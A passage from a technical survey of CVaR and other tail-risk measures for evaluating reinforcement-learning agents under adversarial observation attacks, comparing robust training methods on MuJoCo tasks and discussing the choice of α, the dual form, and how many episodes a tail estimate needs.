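| CVaR of all twenty returns pooled | 0 | 70 | F |
| CVaR for each attacker, then the mean | 50 | 70 | F |
| Mean for each attacker, then CVaR | 80 | 70 | E |

The worst tenth of the pooled returns is two episodes, both with a return of 0. Calculated separately for each attacker, agent E's CVaR is 100 against attacker 1 and 0 against attacker 2, for an average of 50. In the last row, the mean returns against the two attackers are 100 and 80, and the worst tenth of two attackers is the one with the lower mean. A paper could label any of the last three rows "CVaR at 0.10 under attack".

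If every attacker gets the same number of episodes, the pooled figure is never higher than either of the other two. The pooled tail can come entirely from the most damaging attacker, while the separate CVaRs use the worst tenth of each attacker's episodes. Averaging over episodes first mixes bad episodes with good ones before the tail is computed. The mean of the CVaRs can be higher or lower than the CVaR of the means. If attacker 1 always left the agent with 100 and attacker 2 always left it with 0, the mean of the CVaRs would be 50 and the CVaR of the means would be 0.

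It seems best to choose the order that matches how the cases arise. Pooling describes an opponent who picks an attacker at random before each episode, but an opponent who can try both will settle on attacker 2, and from then on only chance varies. That suggests scoring the agent over episodes against each attacker separately, then taking the lowest score. For agent E, the result is 80 if losses average out over many episodes, as they might for a robot sorting parcels, and 0 if each bad episode matters by itself, as it would for a car.

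Taking the worst 5% of episodes against the worst 5% of attackers leaves only 0.25% of all episodes, which is a single episode if there are 20 attackers and 20 episodes against each.

### Six training methods against 2,328 attackers

Andam and colleagues ran the largest evaluation of this kind among the studies discussed here, comparing Advis, the training method their paper introduces, with five others. Advis estimates worst-case returns by reweighting the episodes that ordinary training has already collected. WocaR-RL also estimates them, but trains an extra network to do so. SA-Reg is the penalty that SA-PPO uses. Radial minimises an upper bound on the training loss under attack. SA-ATLA and PA-ATLA train the agent in alternation with a learned attacker, of the SA-RL and PA-AD type respectively. All six methods used PPO, the same small network and two million training steps.

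Each agent then faced 1,296 PA-AD attackers, 600 SA-RL attackers and 432 Robust SARSA attackers. These are the clean returns, followed by the returns under the single most damaging attacker:

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SA-Reg | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| Radial | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| SA-ATLA | 5,401 / 343 | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 |
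| PA-ATLA | 4,294 / 1,934 | 3,106 / 615 | 5,781 / 1,624 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| Advis | 4,781 / 4,111 | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 |

Clean return and worst-case return give nearly opposite rankings on two of the three tasks. WocaR-RL has the highest clean return on HalfCheetah and Walker2d but the lowest worst-case return on all three tasks. On HalfCheetah, Radial ranks last without an attack but second under the strongest attack, which reduces its return by less than 1%. On Hopper, Advis ranks last on clean return and first on worst-case return.

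WocaR-RL's result may understate its robustness. Andam and colleagues tested every method without the SA-Reg penalty that earlier work often added to the others, and that penalty generally makes them more robust. The results for Advis may slightly overstate its robustness. For each method, the researchers tried many hyperparameter settings, dropped agents with poor clean returns, tested the rest against 20 randomly chosen attackers, and tested those that passed against the full set. They then reported the best setting. The grid for Advis contained at least 90 combinations and the grid for SA-Reg at most 72, so Advis had more chances of a good result by luck. That could account for its lead of 83 points over Radial on HalfCheetah, but probably not for its leads of over 400 points on Hopper and over 500 on Walker2d.

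The same paper compares five agents under 432 PA-AD configurations, and both the mean and the median rank agent 1 first despite its catastrophic failures. Andam and colleagues sorted each agent's 432 returns from lowest to highest and plotted them as a curve. They call agent 5 the most robust because its curve does not collapse at the low end. The median depends only on the middle of the curve, so an agent could fail completely against 200 of the 432 attackers without changing its median. Such failures do lower the mean, but agent 1 made up for them with higher returns elsewhere.

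#### The reversal on Walker2d

For the main comparison, Andam and colleagues plotted CVaR over attackers for every α from 0.01 to 0.10. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, Advis is above all five other methods throughout that range, so the choice of α within it doesn't change which method ranks first. On Walker2d, Advis beats SA-Reg up to about α = 0.02, then falls below it.

Two per cent of 2,328 attackers is about 47. SA-Reg's lowest return is 401 and Advis's is 2,155, so for the two averages to meet at that point, some of SA-Reg's 47 worst attackers must have left it with far more than 401. Only a few attackers do the most severe damage. A larger α also includes attackers that barely work, against which an agent earns close to its clean return. SA-Reg's clean return is 1,500 points higher than Advis's, so its lead at larger α may partly reflect how well it walks without an attacker, which the clean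 return already measures.

In a smaller test, Andam and colleagues replaced PPO with another training algorithm, A3C, and used only Robust SARSA attackers. On Hopper, SA-Reg led Radial by 995 to 980 at α = 0.01 but trailed it by 999 to 1,016 at α = 0.05. The standard deviations for these figures range from 46 to 95, so the change in ranking could easily be noise.

#### The attackers on the list

Each attack method's share of the 2,328 attackers depends on how many combinations of its settings Andam and colleagues searched, so the share isn't a probability. They searched 432 combinations for PA-AD, 200 for SA-RL and 144 for Robust SARSA, and ran each with three random seeds, so PA-AD supplies more than half of the attackers. A finer grid for SA-RL would have given that method more weight in the CVaR without making any attacker stronger or weaker. Jordan and colleagues object to averages over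 test environments for the same reason, since several slight variants of one task can outweigh a single task of another kind.

If the list had another 2,328 attackers that did nothing, the worst 233 would make up 5% of it instead of 10%, and the old CVaR at 0.10 would become the new CVaR at 0.05. The agent would look more robust at every fixed α below 1, unless its tail was already flat, but the minimum would stay the same. CVaRs over attackers are therefore comparable between agents that faced the same grid, as in this study, but generally not between papers.

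#### What the interquartile mean hides

Before taking a tail over attackers, Andam and colleagues reduce each attacker's 1,000 episodes to an interquartile mean, which drops the lowest 250 and the highest 250. An attacker that wrecked a quarter of the episodes and left the rest alone would not affect the result. Suppose an agent collects 4,000 in 760 episodes and 0 in 240. Its mean is 3,040 and its CVaR at 0.05 is 0, but its interquartile mean is 4,000. In the example of agents E and F, taking interquartile means first would give agent E a perfect score of 100 against both attackers, so the CVaR over attackers would also be 100.

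The interquartile mean may be hiding rare crashes in the published results. On HalfCheetah, Advis has almost the same interquartile mean under the strongest Robust SARSA attacker (4,119) as under the strongest PA-AD attacker (4,111), but the standard deviations over episodes are 62 and 729. If 3% of the episodes under PA-AD ended near zero and the rest near 4,111, the standard deviation would be about 700 and the interquartile mean wouldn't change. Other patterns could produce the same spread, so confirming crashes would require looking at the individual episodes. The interquartile mean can also understate performance. On Walker2d, SA-Reg has an interquartile mean of 401 and a standard deviation of 2,097, so some episodes must have gone much better.

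The study's CVaR curves thus describe the agent's typical episode against its worst attackers. This is reasonable for comparing training methods without interference from flukes. But it leaves out rare failures within an attack, which matter for a safety case and are among the events a tail measure is supposed to describe. The paper's evaluation library saves the return of every episode, so anyone who runs it can also compute a tail over episodes without further simulation.

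### How to choose α

Andam and colleagues recommend a small α where rare failures are unacceptable and a larger one where performance against a broad set of attacks also matters. This is sensible but leaves a wide range. A table of Hopper results in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) shows how the level can decide a close comparison. It gives the returns of SA (essentially SA-Reg) and WocaR under six attacks:

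| | Worst | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SA | 1,286 | 1,407 | 1,476 | 2,835 | 3,045 | 3,662 | 2,285 |
| WocaR | 1,171 | 1,452 | 2,124 | 3,150 | 3,637 | 3,657 | 2,532 |

SA has the better minimum and the better average over the two worst attacks, at 1,347 against WocaR's 1,312. Over the three worst, WocaR has the better average, at 1,582 against 1,390. The order flips at α ≈ 0.35. A level that high would normally be hard to defend as a "tail", but with only six attacks, every α up to 0.17 gives the minimum, which leaves little room between the worst case and a broad average.

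For episodes, α is easy to interpret, since a level of 0.05 covers the worst one in twenty. A delivery robot that makes 200 trips a day will have about ten trips that bad every day. If its operator can tolerate one disaster a month, the relevant level is about 1 in 6,000, and α = 0.05 mixes the episodes that matter with about 300 times as many that don't. Estimating such a small tail takes many episodes, which is often why people choose 0.05 instead. Behzadian and colleagues and Bates and colleagues both use or recommend 0.05, but their agreement doesn't mean much because the former apply it to models of the environment and the latter to rollouts.

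For attackers, α can be interpreted as a measure of how hard the opponent will try. An opponent who draws n configurations at random from the evaluator's grid has a 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ chance of hitting at least one in the worst fraction α. For the worst 2%, the chance is about even after 34 tries and 95% after 149. Andam and colleagues needed about 8,292 CPU-hours per task to run six agents against 2,328 attackers each, or a little over half an hour per attacker. At that rate, 149 tries would take about 90 CPU-hours, which is a small amount of compute. On Walker2d, an opponent who has that much compute and can test attackers on the agent will probably find one from the part of the distribution where SA-Reg does worse than Advis on average. The minimum is therefore the natural score for a determined opponent. The main reason to use a small positive α instead is that the minimum depends on one attacker,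 whose result may be partly luck.

Plotting CVaR over a range of levels avoids having to pick one. If the curves don't cross, the ranking is the same throughout that range, and if they do, a reader can see where it changes. Someone who must report a single level should choose it before seeing the results. Otherwise, researchers proposing a new method can pick whichever of α = 0.01 and α = 0.05 ranks their method first. Chan and colleagues designed their metrics to have as few adjustable parameters as possible for this reason.

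### Does worst-case scoring reward over-cautious agents?

An agent can get a high worst-case return by doing very little. Hopper gives the robot one point for every time step it stays upright, in addition to the reward for moving forward, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps. A robot that could stand still for the whole episode, regardless of its sensor readings, would collect about 1,000 points with or without an attack. That is more than the worst-case returns of four of the six methods that Andam and colleagues tested, even though the robot would fail at its task of hopping forward. Walker2d gives the same bonus, and standing still would also beat four of the six methods there. HalfCheetah has no such bonus, so a robot that stood still would earn about zero and beat only WocaR-RL.

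Dropping agents with poor clean returns before the main test, as Andam and colleagues did, excludes the most extreme cases, but the ranking of the remaining agents still ignores clean return. On Hopper, Advis earns 955 points less than SA-Reg when nobody attacks and 441 points more under the strongest attacker. If a share p of episodes is under that attack and the rest are clean, the two agents have the same average return when 955(1 − p) = 441p, which gives p = 0.68. An operator who expects attacks in fewer than two-thirds of episodes would therefore earn more with SA-Reg. The same calculation gives 0.46 on Walker2d and 0.28 on HalfCheetah, where Advis earns 122 points less without an attack. The calculation assumes that good episodes can make up for bad ones. If a low return means a wrecked robot, or if the opponent can attack whenever it likes, the worst case deserves more weight than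 the calculation gives it.

Caution can also come from how researchers calculate a worst case. Robust planning methods often build a region of models that contains the true one with, say, 80% confidence, and then guarantee the return of the worst model in the region. In the three-outcome example, Lobo and colleagues find that this guarantees a return of only 0.025, because the region includes a model with an 18% chance of the bad outcome. The percentile itself is at least 0.15. With a region of a different shape, Behzadian and colleagues get −0.06 for the same problem, and stretching the region to fit the rewards raises that to 0.16. A policy chosen by the lower figures would be avoiding dangers that an 80% guarantee doesn't have to cover.

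Schott and colleagues raise a related concern that training for classical worst cases can distort how the agent behaves when there is no attack. Their alternative limits how much of the achievable reward an attack may destroy. Its parameter, also called α, gives more weight to the worst case when it is below 0.5 and to clean performance when it is above 0.5, so it is not a tail level.

The objection is a good reason not to rank agents by a tail measure alone. It is a weaker reason to reject tail measures altogether, because an evaluator can set a minimum score on one and rank the agents that meet it by clean return. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, train agents in this way, maximising clean return subject to a floor on worst-case return. In the table of six methods, only SA-Reg and Advis meet a floor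 of 1,000 on Hopper, and SA-Reg ranks first with a clean return of 3,555. Only Advis meets a floor of 1,500. On Walker2d, only PA-ATLA and Advis meet a floor of 1,000, and PA-ATLA ranks first with a clean return of 5,781, although it has neither the highest clean return nor the highest worst-case return of the six methods. The evaluator now has to justify the floor instead of α, but people who know the task can debate a requirement such as "the robot must earn at least 1,000 under any attack we can find".

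## Does CVaR measured without an attack say anything about performance under one?

Computing the CVaR of episodes already run without an attack takes far less work than attacking an agent thoroughly. A theorem shows that this clean CVaR equals the agent's expected return against an adversary with a limited budget for changing the odds of events in the environment. An observation attacker instead changes what the agent sees, so the theorem does not show that clean CVaR measures robustness to observation attacks.

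### CVaR as a worst case over probabilities

Besides the average over percentile returns and the maximum over thresholds, CVaR has a third formula, known as the dual form. For returns, it is

CVaR_α(Z) = min over ξ of E[ξZ], subject to 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1.

An adversary chooses the weight ξ for each outcome. A weight of 3 makes the outcome three times as likely, and a weight of 0 removes it. The condition E[ξ] = 1 keeps the probabilities adding up to 1, and the upper limit stops any outcome from becoming more than 1/α times as likely.

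Agent A collects −500 in one episode out of twenty and 100 in the rest. At α = 0.10, the adversary can make any outcome up to ten times as likely. It raises the probability of −500 from 0.05 to 0.50 and leaves the other 0.50 on 100, for an expected return of −200, which is the same CVaR that the sorted list gives. The two always agree because the adversary's best plan is to multiply the probabilities of the worst outcomes by 1/α until they total 1, and those outcomes are the worst fraction α. At α = 0.05, the adversary can make the bad episode twenty times as likely, and therefore certain, so the CVaR is −500.

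### Spreading the budget over an episode

Chow and colleagues worked out what this reweighting means for an agent that acts over many steps. At each step t, their adversary multiplies the probabilities of the possible next states by factors δ_t, which must leave the probabilities adding up to 1. The probability of a whole trajectory, meaning the sequence of states in an episode, then changes by the product of the factors along it. If that product may not exceed η on any trajectory, the worst expected return that the adversary can cause is the CVaR at level 1/η:

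CVaR_(1/η)(Z) = min over δ of E_δ[Z], subject to δ₁ · δ₂ · … · δ_T ≤ η on every trajectory.

The proof is short. The product is the weight on the whole trajectory. It lies between 0 and η and averages 1, so it satisfies the conditions of the dual form with 1/α = η. (Chow and colleagues write each factor as a function of the current and previous state only. That is enough if the state records the reward collected so far. Otherwise the adversary has to remember more of the episode.)

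Suppose a delivery robot crosses two streets. Each crossing has a 20% chance of a delay, and the return is 100 minus 50 for every delay. With η = 10, which corresponds to α = 0.10, the adversary can change the probabilities as follows:

| Delays | Return | Original probability | Probability after reweighting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 | 0.64 | 0 |
| One | 50 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Two | 0 | 0.04 | 0.40 |

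The mean return is 80. The worst tenth of episodes consists of the 4% with two delays and another 6% with one, so the CVaR is (0.04 × 0 + 0.06 × 50)/0.10 = 30. The adversary reaches the same figure in two moves:

1. At the first crossing, it raises the probability of a delay from 0.2 to 1, a factor of 5.
2. Only a factor of 10/5 = 2 remains, so at the second crossing it can raise the probability of a delay from 0.2 to 0.4 but no further.

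The robot now collects 0 with probability 0.4 and 50 with probability 0.6, which averages 30.

Godbout, Raparthy and colleagues (2021) use this result in *ACREL* to train an agent against a learned adversary. After each step, they divide the remaining budget by the factor by which the adversary multiplied the probability of what happened, so the budget grows if the adversary had made that outcome less likely. For example, if the adversary makes a second crossing without a delay 0.75 times as likely, and the robot still gets through without one, the budget rises from 2 to about 2.7.

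### Adversaries that can do their worst at every step

If the adversary could use the full factor of 10 at each crossing, it could make both delays certain, and the robot would collect 0. This corresponds to what Rigter calls dynamic CVaR, which reapplies CVaR at every step. Osogami (2012) showed in *Robustness and Risk-Sensitivity in Markov Decision Processes* that minimising certain iterated risk measures is equivalent to minimising the worst-case expected cost when the environment's parameters are uncertain.

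Chow and colleagues describe the iterated version as "very conservative", because the worst can happen at every step. With ten crossings, the chance of ten delays is about one in ten million. An adversary with a fresh budget at each crossing can make all ten delays certain, but an adversary with one budget for the whole episode would need an η of about ten million to do the same.

An observation attacker may also change every observation by up to ε, however much it changed earlier ones. The adversary behind clean CVaR has a single budget for the whole episode and has to save it for the moments that matter most. So even if an observation attack only changed the odds of events, clean CVaR at an ordinary α could greatly underestimate the damage.

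### Why observation attacks fall outside the theorem

A larger problem is that the adversary Godbout and colleagues describe can only multiply the probabilities of next states, so a state with zero probability stays at zero. They note this limit and assume random transitions because of it. An attacker who changes observations isn't limited in this way. A small change in the observation can make the agent take an action that it never takes in the true state, and this action can lead to states that never occur in clean episodes.

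Clean CVaR contains no information about robustness if the environment and policy are deterministic and every episode starts in the same state, because all clean episodes are then identical. Suppose agent G walks along the edge of a cliff, while agent H takes a slightly longer route further from the edge. If an attacker shifts the position each agent observes by one cell, G turns too early and falls, whereas H makes a small detour.

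| | Agent G | Agent H | Better agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean mean | 95 | 90 | G |
| Clean CVaR, at any α | 95 | 90 | G |
| Return under attack | −500 | 85 | H |

Lowering α normally makes CVaR more conservative, but here it has no effect because the list of clean returns contains only one value. Agent G's clean CVaR would still be 95 if no observation error could harm it.

Most evaluations have some randomness. Episodes may start from slightly different positions, and many policies for simulated robots draw their actions from a normal distribution. Fewer trajectories then have a probability of exactly zero, but an attack can still increase a trajectory's probability by more than CVaR allows. CVaR at 0.05 allows an increase of at most a factor of 20 over the whole episode. If an attack makes the agent certain to take an action that it would otherwise take 1% of the time, it multiplies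 the trajectory's probability by 100 in one step, and by 10,000 in two such steps.

Small changes at each step also compound over an episode. Suppose an action is a single number drawn from a normal distribution, and an attack shifts the mean of that distribution by half a standard deviation at every step. The logarithm of the factor then grows by 0.125 per step on average, so in a typical attacked episode the factor exceeds 20 after about 24 steps. Over the 1,000 steps of a full Hopper episode, it reaches about 10⁵⁴.

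The same arithmetic shows when clean CVaR does give a guarantee. Suppose no permitted change to the observation can make any action more than 1.01 times as likely as it would be in the true state. In a 100-step episode, the attacker can then make no trajectory more than 1.01¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7 times as likely. The expected return under any attack within the budget therefore can't fall below the clean CVaR at α = 1/2.7, or about 0.37, which is a useful guarantee. But in a 1,000-step episode the factor is about 21,000, so the guarantee is only the average over the worst one in 21,000 clean episodes. To get any guarantee, the evaluator also has to know how strongly the policy reacts to changed observations, which clean returns don't measure.

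In practice, sampled trajectories also "may never encounter adverse outcomes", as Pan, Seita and colleagues (2019) point out in *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. If none of 50 clean episodes contains a crash, reweighting them cannot produce one, even if crashes have a positive probability.

### Do agents trained for CVaR hold up better?

Training for a good clean CVaR could still help against disturbances that the theorem doesn't cover, for example by teaching the agent to avoid dangerous places.

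An experiment by Chow and colleagues supports this for changes to the environment. A simulated robot had to cross a 64 × 53 grid with 80 obstacles, and 5% of its moves went in a random direction. One policy minimised the average cost and another minimised the CVaR of the cost at α = 0.11. The researchers tested both on altered maps, where each obstacle had a 50% chance of moving by one cell. In 400 runs, the average-cost policy failed more than 120 times and the CVaR policy failed 5 times. The cost of the CVaR policy's successful runs was only 4% higher.

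The theorem does not explain this result, because an obstacle in a previously empty cell causes a collision that had zero probability on the original map. A more likely explanation is that the random moves in planning and the displaced obstacles in testing both make routes near obstacles riskier, so keeping a distance helps with both. Chow and colleagues intended the altered maps to imitate measurement errors, which makes the test somewhat similar to an observation attack. But the errors were random and stayed fixed during a run, whereas an attacker chooses a harmful error at each step.

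#### The flaw in the planning method

Chow and colleagues computed their policies with a dynamic programme, a method that breaks a long task into one-step decisions. It stores the best CVaR the agent can achieve from each state at each tail level. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) found in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that this method can miss the optimal policy. In their counterexample, it estimates a CVaR of 100 for an action whose true CVaR is 0.

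The error arises because the dynamic programme lets the agent choose after the adversary. The adversary decides how much probability to move to each next state, which determines the tail level that applies there. The programme then picks the agent's best later action for that level. A real agent has to commit to its policy before the adversary chooses, so the computed value can be too high.

The error disappears when the policy is fixed, because there is no later action left to optimise. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) likewise treats the decomposition as valid for a given policy and traces the failure to a gap between the computed value and the policy's actual CVaR. Proposition 1, the equivalence between CVaR and a budgeted adversary, still holds because it concerns a fixed policy. An evaluator who sorts the returns of a finished agent doesn't use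 the dynamic programme. The grid-world failure counts also stand, because they come from simulated runs. However, the policy called risk-averse may not have had the best possible CVaR.

#### CPPO: changed dynamics and changed observations

Ying, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk*, tested agents directly on changed observations. Their method, CPPO, is PPO with the constraint that the CVaR of the return stay above a threshold, which they adjust during training.

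The justification is a bound on how much return an agent can lose when its observations change. The bound depends on how much the action probabilities change and on the gap in expected return between the best and the worst state. CPPO is designed to shrink the gap by raising returns in the worst episodes, but its CVaR constraint doesn't limit the change in action probabilities. If an attack can replace the agent's action completely, the bound permits any loss. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, for example, discounted returns lie between −100 and 100, and one term of the bound alone reaches 200, the largest possible loss. Clean episodes may also never visit the worst state, in which case their CVaR contains no information about it.

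Ying and colleagues trained ten agents per method on five MuJoCo tasks. At test time, they changed the robot's mass, which alters the dynamics, or added random Gaussian noise or one-step FGSM perturbations to the observations. They report that CPPO achieved higher average returns than the other methods on several tasks when the mass changed, especially Swimmer and Hopper. They also report significant gains for CPPO on these two tasks under random noise, and on these two and HalfCheetah under FGSM.

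This is weak evidence that training for CVaR can help against observation attacks. CPPO also had the highest clean return on all five tasks (on Swimmer, 183 against PPO's 122), so it could have stayed ahead under attack even if it lost the same share of its return as the other agents. One-step FGSM is also a weak test, because it targets only the current decision.

The results for PG-CMDP, an older CVaR-based method, show why a small loss under disturbance isn't enough either. Ying and colleagues describe it as robust to both kinds of disturbance, but its clean return on Ant was 7, compared with 3,372 for PPO, so it had little return to lose. VPG, a basic algorithm that doesn't use CVaR, was stable for the same reason.

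CPPO's advantage without a disturbance did not hold up in a later comparison. Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2025), in *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, included both PPO and CPPO among their baselines. These are the average returns under standard physics on the three tasks with walking or hopping robots that both papers tested:

| Study and method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
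| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ying and colleagues, PPO | 2,726 | 3,245 | 2,946 |
| Ying and colleagues, CPPO | 3,145 | 3,681 | 3,194 |
| Foffano and colleagues, PPO | 2,999 | 2,408 | 1,894 |
| Foffano and colleagues, CPPO | 2,596 | 2,173 | 2,164 |

Foffano and colleagues found that CPPO did worse than PPO on four of their five tasks. Their standard errors on the three tasks in the table range from about 300 to 550 points, so the order could be noise. The two papers also used different implementations of PPO. Still, Ying and colleagues' explanation that penalising bad episodes also raises the average doesn't seem to hold reliably.

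#### Adversarial diffusion: changed dynamics only

Foffano and colleagues' method, AD-RRL, applies the dual form during training. It produces artificial stretches of experience with a diffusion model, a generator that repeatedly refines random noise. The method steers the generator towards low returns, but limits the steering with the aim of making no trajectory more than 1/α times as likely. The agent trains on these stretches. Each is ten steps long and starts from a recorded state, so the adversary has a new budget for every stretch. This makes it more pessimistic than an adversary with a single budget for the whole episode.

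AD-RRL was trained under standard physics and tested with different masses, friction, gravity and motor strengths, using five training runs per method. None of the tests changed the agent's observations. AD-RRL matched or beat the other methods in most tests. The comparison with PolyGRAD, which AD-RRL extends, is the most informative because the two share most of their design. On Hopper, PolyGRAD had a slightly higher return under standard physics (3,347 against 3,280) but lost more of it when the physics changed, so a higher initial return can't explain AD-RRL's advantage there.

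Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't cover these tests either. MuJoCo's physics is deterministic, so a heavier robot usually ends up in states that the original robot could not have reached with the same action. AD-RRL also did worse under some extreme changes, such as a much heavier cart in a pole-balancing task. Foffano and colleagues suspect that this is because their generator produces trajectories that are difficult but still plausible under the original dynamics, so it rarely generates the ones that extreme changes lead to. If they are right, the limit of reweighting explains these worse results.

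Training against the disturbance itself can work better. M2TD3, one of the baselines, trains for the worst case within a chosen range of physical parameters. With twice as much training data as AD-RRL, it matched AD-RRL's return on Walker2d under standard physics and exceeded it when the physics changed. On Hopper, however, its policy remained poor.

None of these studies measures the clean CVaR of finished agents and checks whether it predicts their returns under attack. They provide evidence about a training method, which can make agents more robust even if the number it optimises poorly predicts which agents are more robust. A direct test would run the same observation attacks on agents with similar clean means but different clean CVaRs.

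## How many episodes and attackers does a tail estimate need?

CVaR at level α averages only about αn of the n returns in a sample, so the estimate depends on far fewer episodes than were run. Mohan and colleagues ran 120 episodes per attack budget, which leaves six in the 5% tail. Andam and colleagues tested 432 PA-AD configurations, so the worst 1% contains about four attackers.

Banks have the same problem with forecasts of large losses. A window of 250 trading days contains about six days on which the loss exceeds a well-calibrated 97.5% forecast. *Comparing tail forecasts* (Coelho, 2026) shows that a comparison of two such forecasts depends on these few days, and concludes that their number is the effective sample size. *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning* (Mansouri, 2026) proves that changing one of n records can move the estimated CVaR at level α by up to B/(αn), where B is the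 width of the range of possible values. If returns lie between 0 and 4,000, changing one of 120 episodes can move the CVaR at 0.05 by up to 667 points and the mean by up to 33.

Sampling error from the choice of attackers matters only if the result is supposed to hold for attackers that weren't tested, such as the same configurations with new random seeds. An evaluator who tests every configuration on a fixed grid knows the tail for that grid, apart from the noise in each attacker's episodes.

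### Rare failures that never show up

Suppose agent J collects 3,000 in 99% of episodes and 0 in the remaining 1%. Its true CVaR at 0.05 is 2,400. An evaluation with 120 episodes gives one of the following results:

| Failures in 120 episodes | Probability | Estimated CVaR at 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 30% | 3,000 |
| 1 | 36% | 2,500 |
| 2 | 22% | 2,000 |
| 3 | 9% | 1,500 |
| 4 or more | 3% | 1,000 or less |

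The estimate is almost exactly right on average, but it is too high in two evaluations out of three. Its standard error is about 545 points, compared with 27 for the mean return. In 30% of evaluations (0.99¹²⁰), the failure never occurs and the agent looks perfect. It takes 299 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, and a single occurrence still gives little information about how often it happens.

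If an agent has no failures in n episodes, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is roughly 3/n. For 120 episodes the limit is 2.5%, so failures could still make up half of the worst 5% of episodes.

### Guarantees for CVaR and for the mean

A concentration bound limits how far an estimate is likely to be from the true value. Brown proved one for CVaR in 2007, which Pariente and Indelman (2025), in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies*, restate for losses. In terms of returns, with Ĉ for the estimated CVaR, it is

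P( Ĉ − CVaR_α > (b − a) · √(5 ln(3/δ) / (αn)) ) ≤ δ.

The bound assumes that episodes are independent and that returns vary continuously between known limits a and b. It applies to estimates that make the agent look better than it is, which are more dangerous than errors in the other direction.

Suppose a robot's return must lie between 0 and 4,000, and an evaluator wants 95% confidence that the CVaR at 0.05 is not overstated by more than 400 points. Then δ = 0.05, the tolerance is a tenth of the range, and n = 5 ln(60)/(0.05 × 0.1²), or about 41,000 episodes. With 120 episodes, the margin of error is 1.85 times the range, so the bound gives no information.

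For a mean over n episodes, Hoeffding's inequality, as stated in *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026), limits the chance of an error larger than a fraction t of the range to exp(−2nt²). A mean therefore needs 150 episodes for the same tolerance and confidence, while CVaR needs about 273 times as many. A factor of 20 comes from 1/α, and the other factor of nearly 14 comes from the constants in Brown's bound, which later work has reduced in some cases.

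Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, derived bounds from the sorted sample. They report that their bounds are tighter than Brown's in most of their experiments. Mhammedi, Guedj and Williamson (2020), in *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk*, proved one that becomes narrower when the tail losses are small. These are the sample sizes for the robot example:

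| Bound | Episodes at α = 0.05 | Episodes at α = 0.01 | Limits the evaluator must know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean, Hoeffding | 150 | 150 | lowest and highest return |
| CVaR, Brown | 41,000 | 205,000 | lowest and highest return |
| CVaR, Thomas and Learned-Miller | 34,000 | 843,000 | lowest return |
| CVaR, Mhammedi and colleagues | 6,800 | 34,000 | lowest and highest return |

The widths of the last two bounds depend on the returns, so these rows assume a tail in which every return is 3,000.

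#### How α enters

For a fixed threshold w, the CVaR formula divides the average shortfall below w by α. The shortfall can be as large as the range B, but it is zero in all but about a fraction α of episodes. After division by α, its variance is therefore at most about B²/α, and the standard error over n episodes is at most about B/√(αn). A method that uses this variance needs a number of episodes proportional to 1/α, while a method that uses only the range, B/α, needs a number proportional to 1/α². This is why the bound of Thomas and Learned-Miller requires 25 times as many episodes at α = 0.01 as at α = 0.05, while the other two CVaR bounds require 5 times as many.

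Mansouri shows that the best possible error over all distributions on a bounded range is of order B/√(αn), so no estimator can remove the factor 1/α in general.

#### What the newer results add

The 2025 paper by Pariente and Indelman arrives at the same bounds as Thomas and Learned-Miller, but in a form that is easier to interpret. For returns that cannot fall below a, with probability at least 1 − δ,

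CVaR_α ≥ (e/α) · a + (1 − e/α) · Ĉ_(α−e), where e = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

The margin e allows for the sample containing too few bad episodes. The formula assigns the lowest possible return to a share e of all episodes and fills the rest of the tail with the worst returns observed. If e is at least α, the whole tail gets the lowest possible return and the guarantee is useless. At α = 0.05 and 95% confidence, this happens with any sample of fewer than 600 episodes.

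The formula uses the lowest possible return, not the highest. The 2019 paper had these reversed, and *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata* (Thomas, 2020) corrects the mistake. An evaluator therefore needs a reliable lower bound on returns, preferably derived from the reward function, because later returns could fall below the lowest seen so far. On HalfCheetah, for example, attacks can push returns well below zero.

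Pariente and Indelman also bound the CVaR of one quantity using that of another whose cumulative distribution differs by at most a known amount. This could let an evaluator use a fast, approximate simulator. But if the simulator's cumulative distribution of returns may be off by one percentage point, a fifth of the 5% tail remains unknown. Pariente and Indelman (2026) apply such bounds to planning in *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees*. They also point out that the 2019 bounds, unlike Brown's, don't require a continuous distribution, which matters for games like Pong, where many episodes have the same score.

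Some tasks have no hard limits on the return. For losses with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, Mhammedi and colleagues give a bound with explicit constants, although its main term grows with 1/α rather than 1/√α. An earlier bound in *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (Kolla, Prashanth and colleagues, 2018) covers only overestimates of the loss, so it can't rule out an inflated score, and it depends on the unknown density of losses near the quantile. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) extends the theory to losses whose variance may be infinite.

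#### A cheaper guarantee from a fixed threshold

CVaR is the maximum value of its formula over all thresholds w, so the formula's value at any single threshold can't exceed CVaR. An evaluator can therefore fix w before the test, put an upper confidence limit on the average shortfall below w, and obtain a lower confidence limit on CVaR. The average shortfall is an ordinary mean, so the evaluator can use the newest confidence intervals for means. For example, *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data* (2026) proposes an interval that is valid at any sample size and is designed to adapt to the observed variance.

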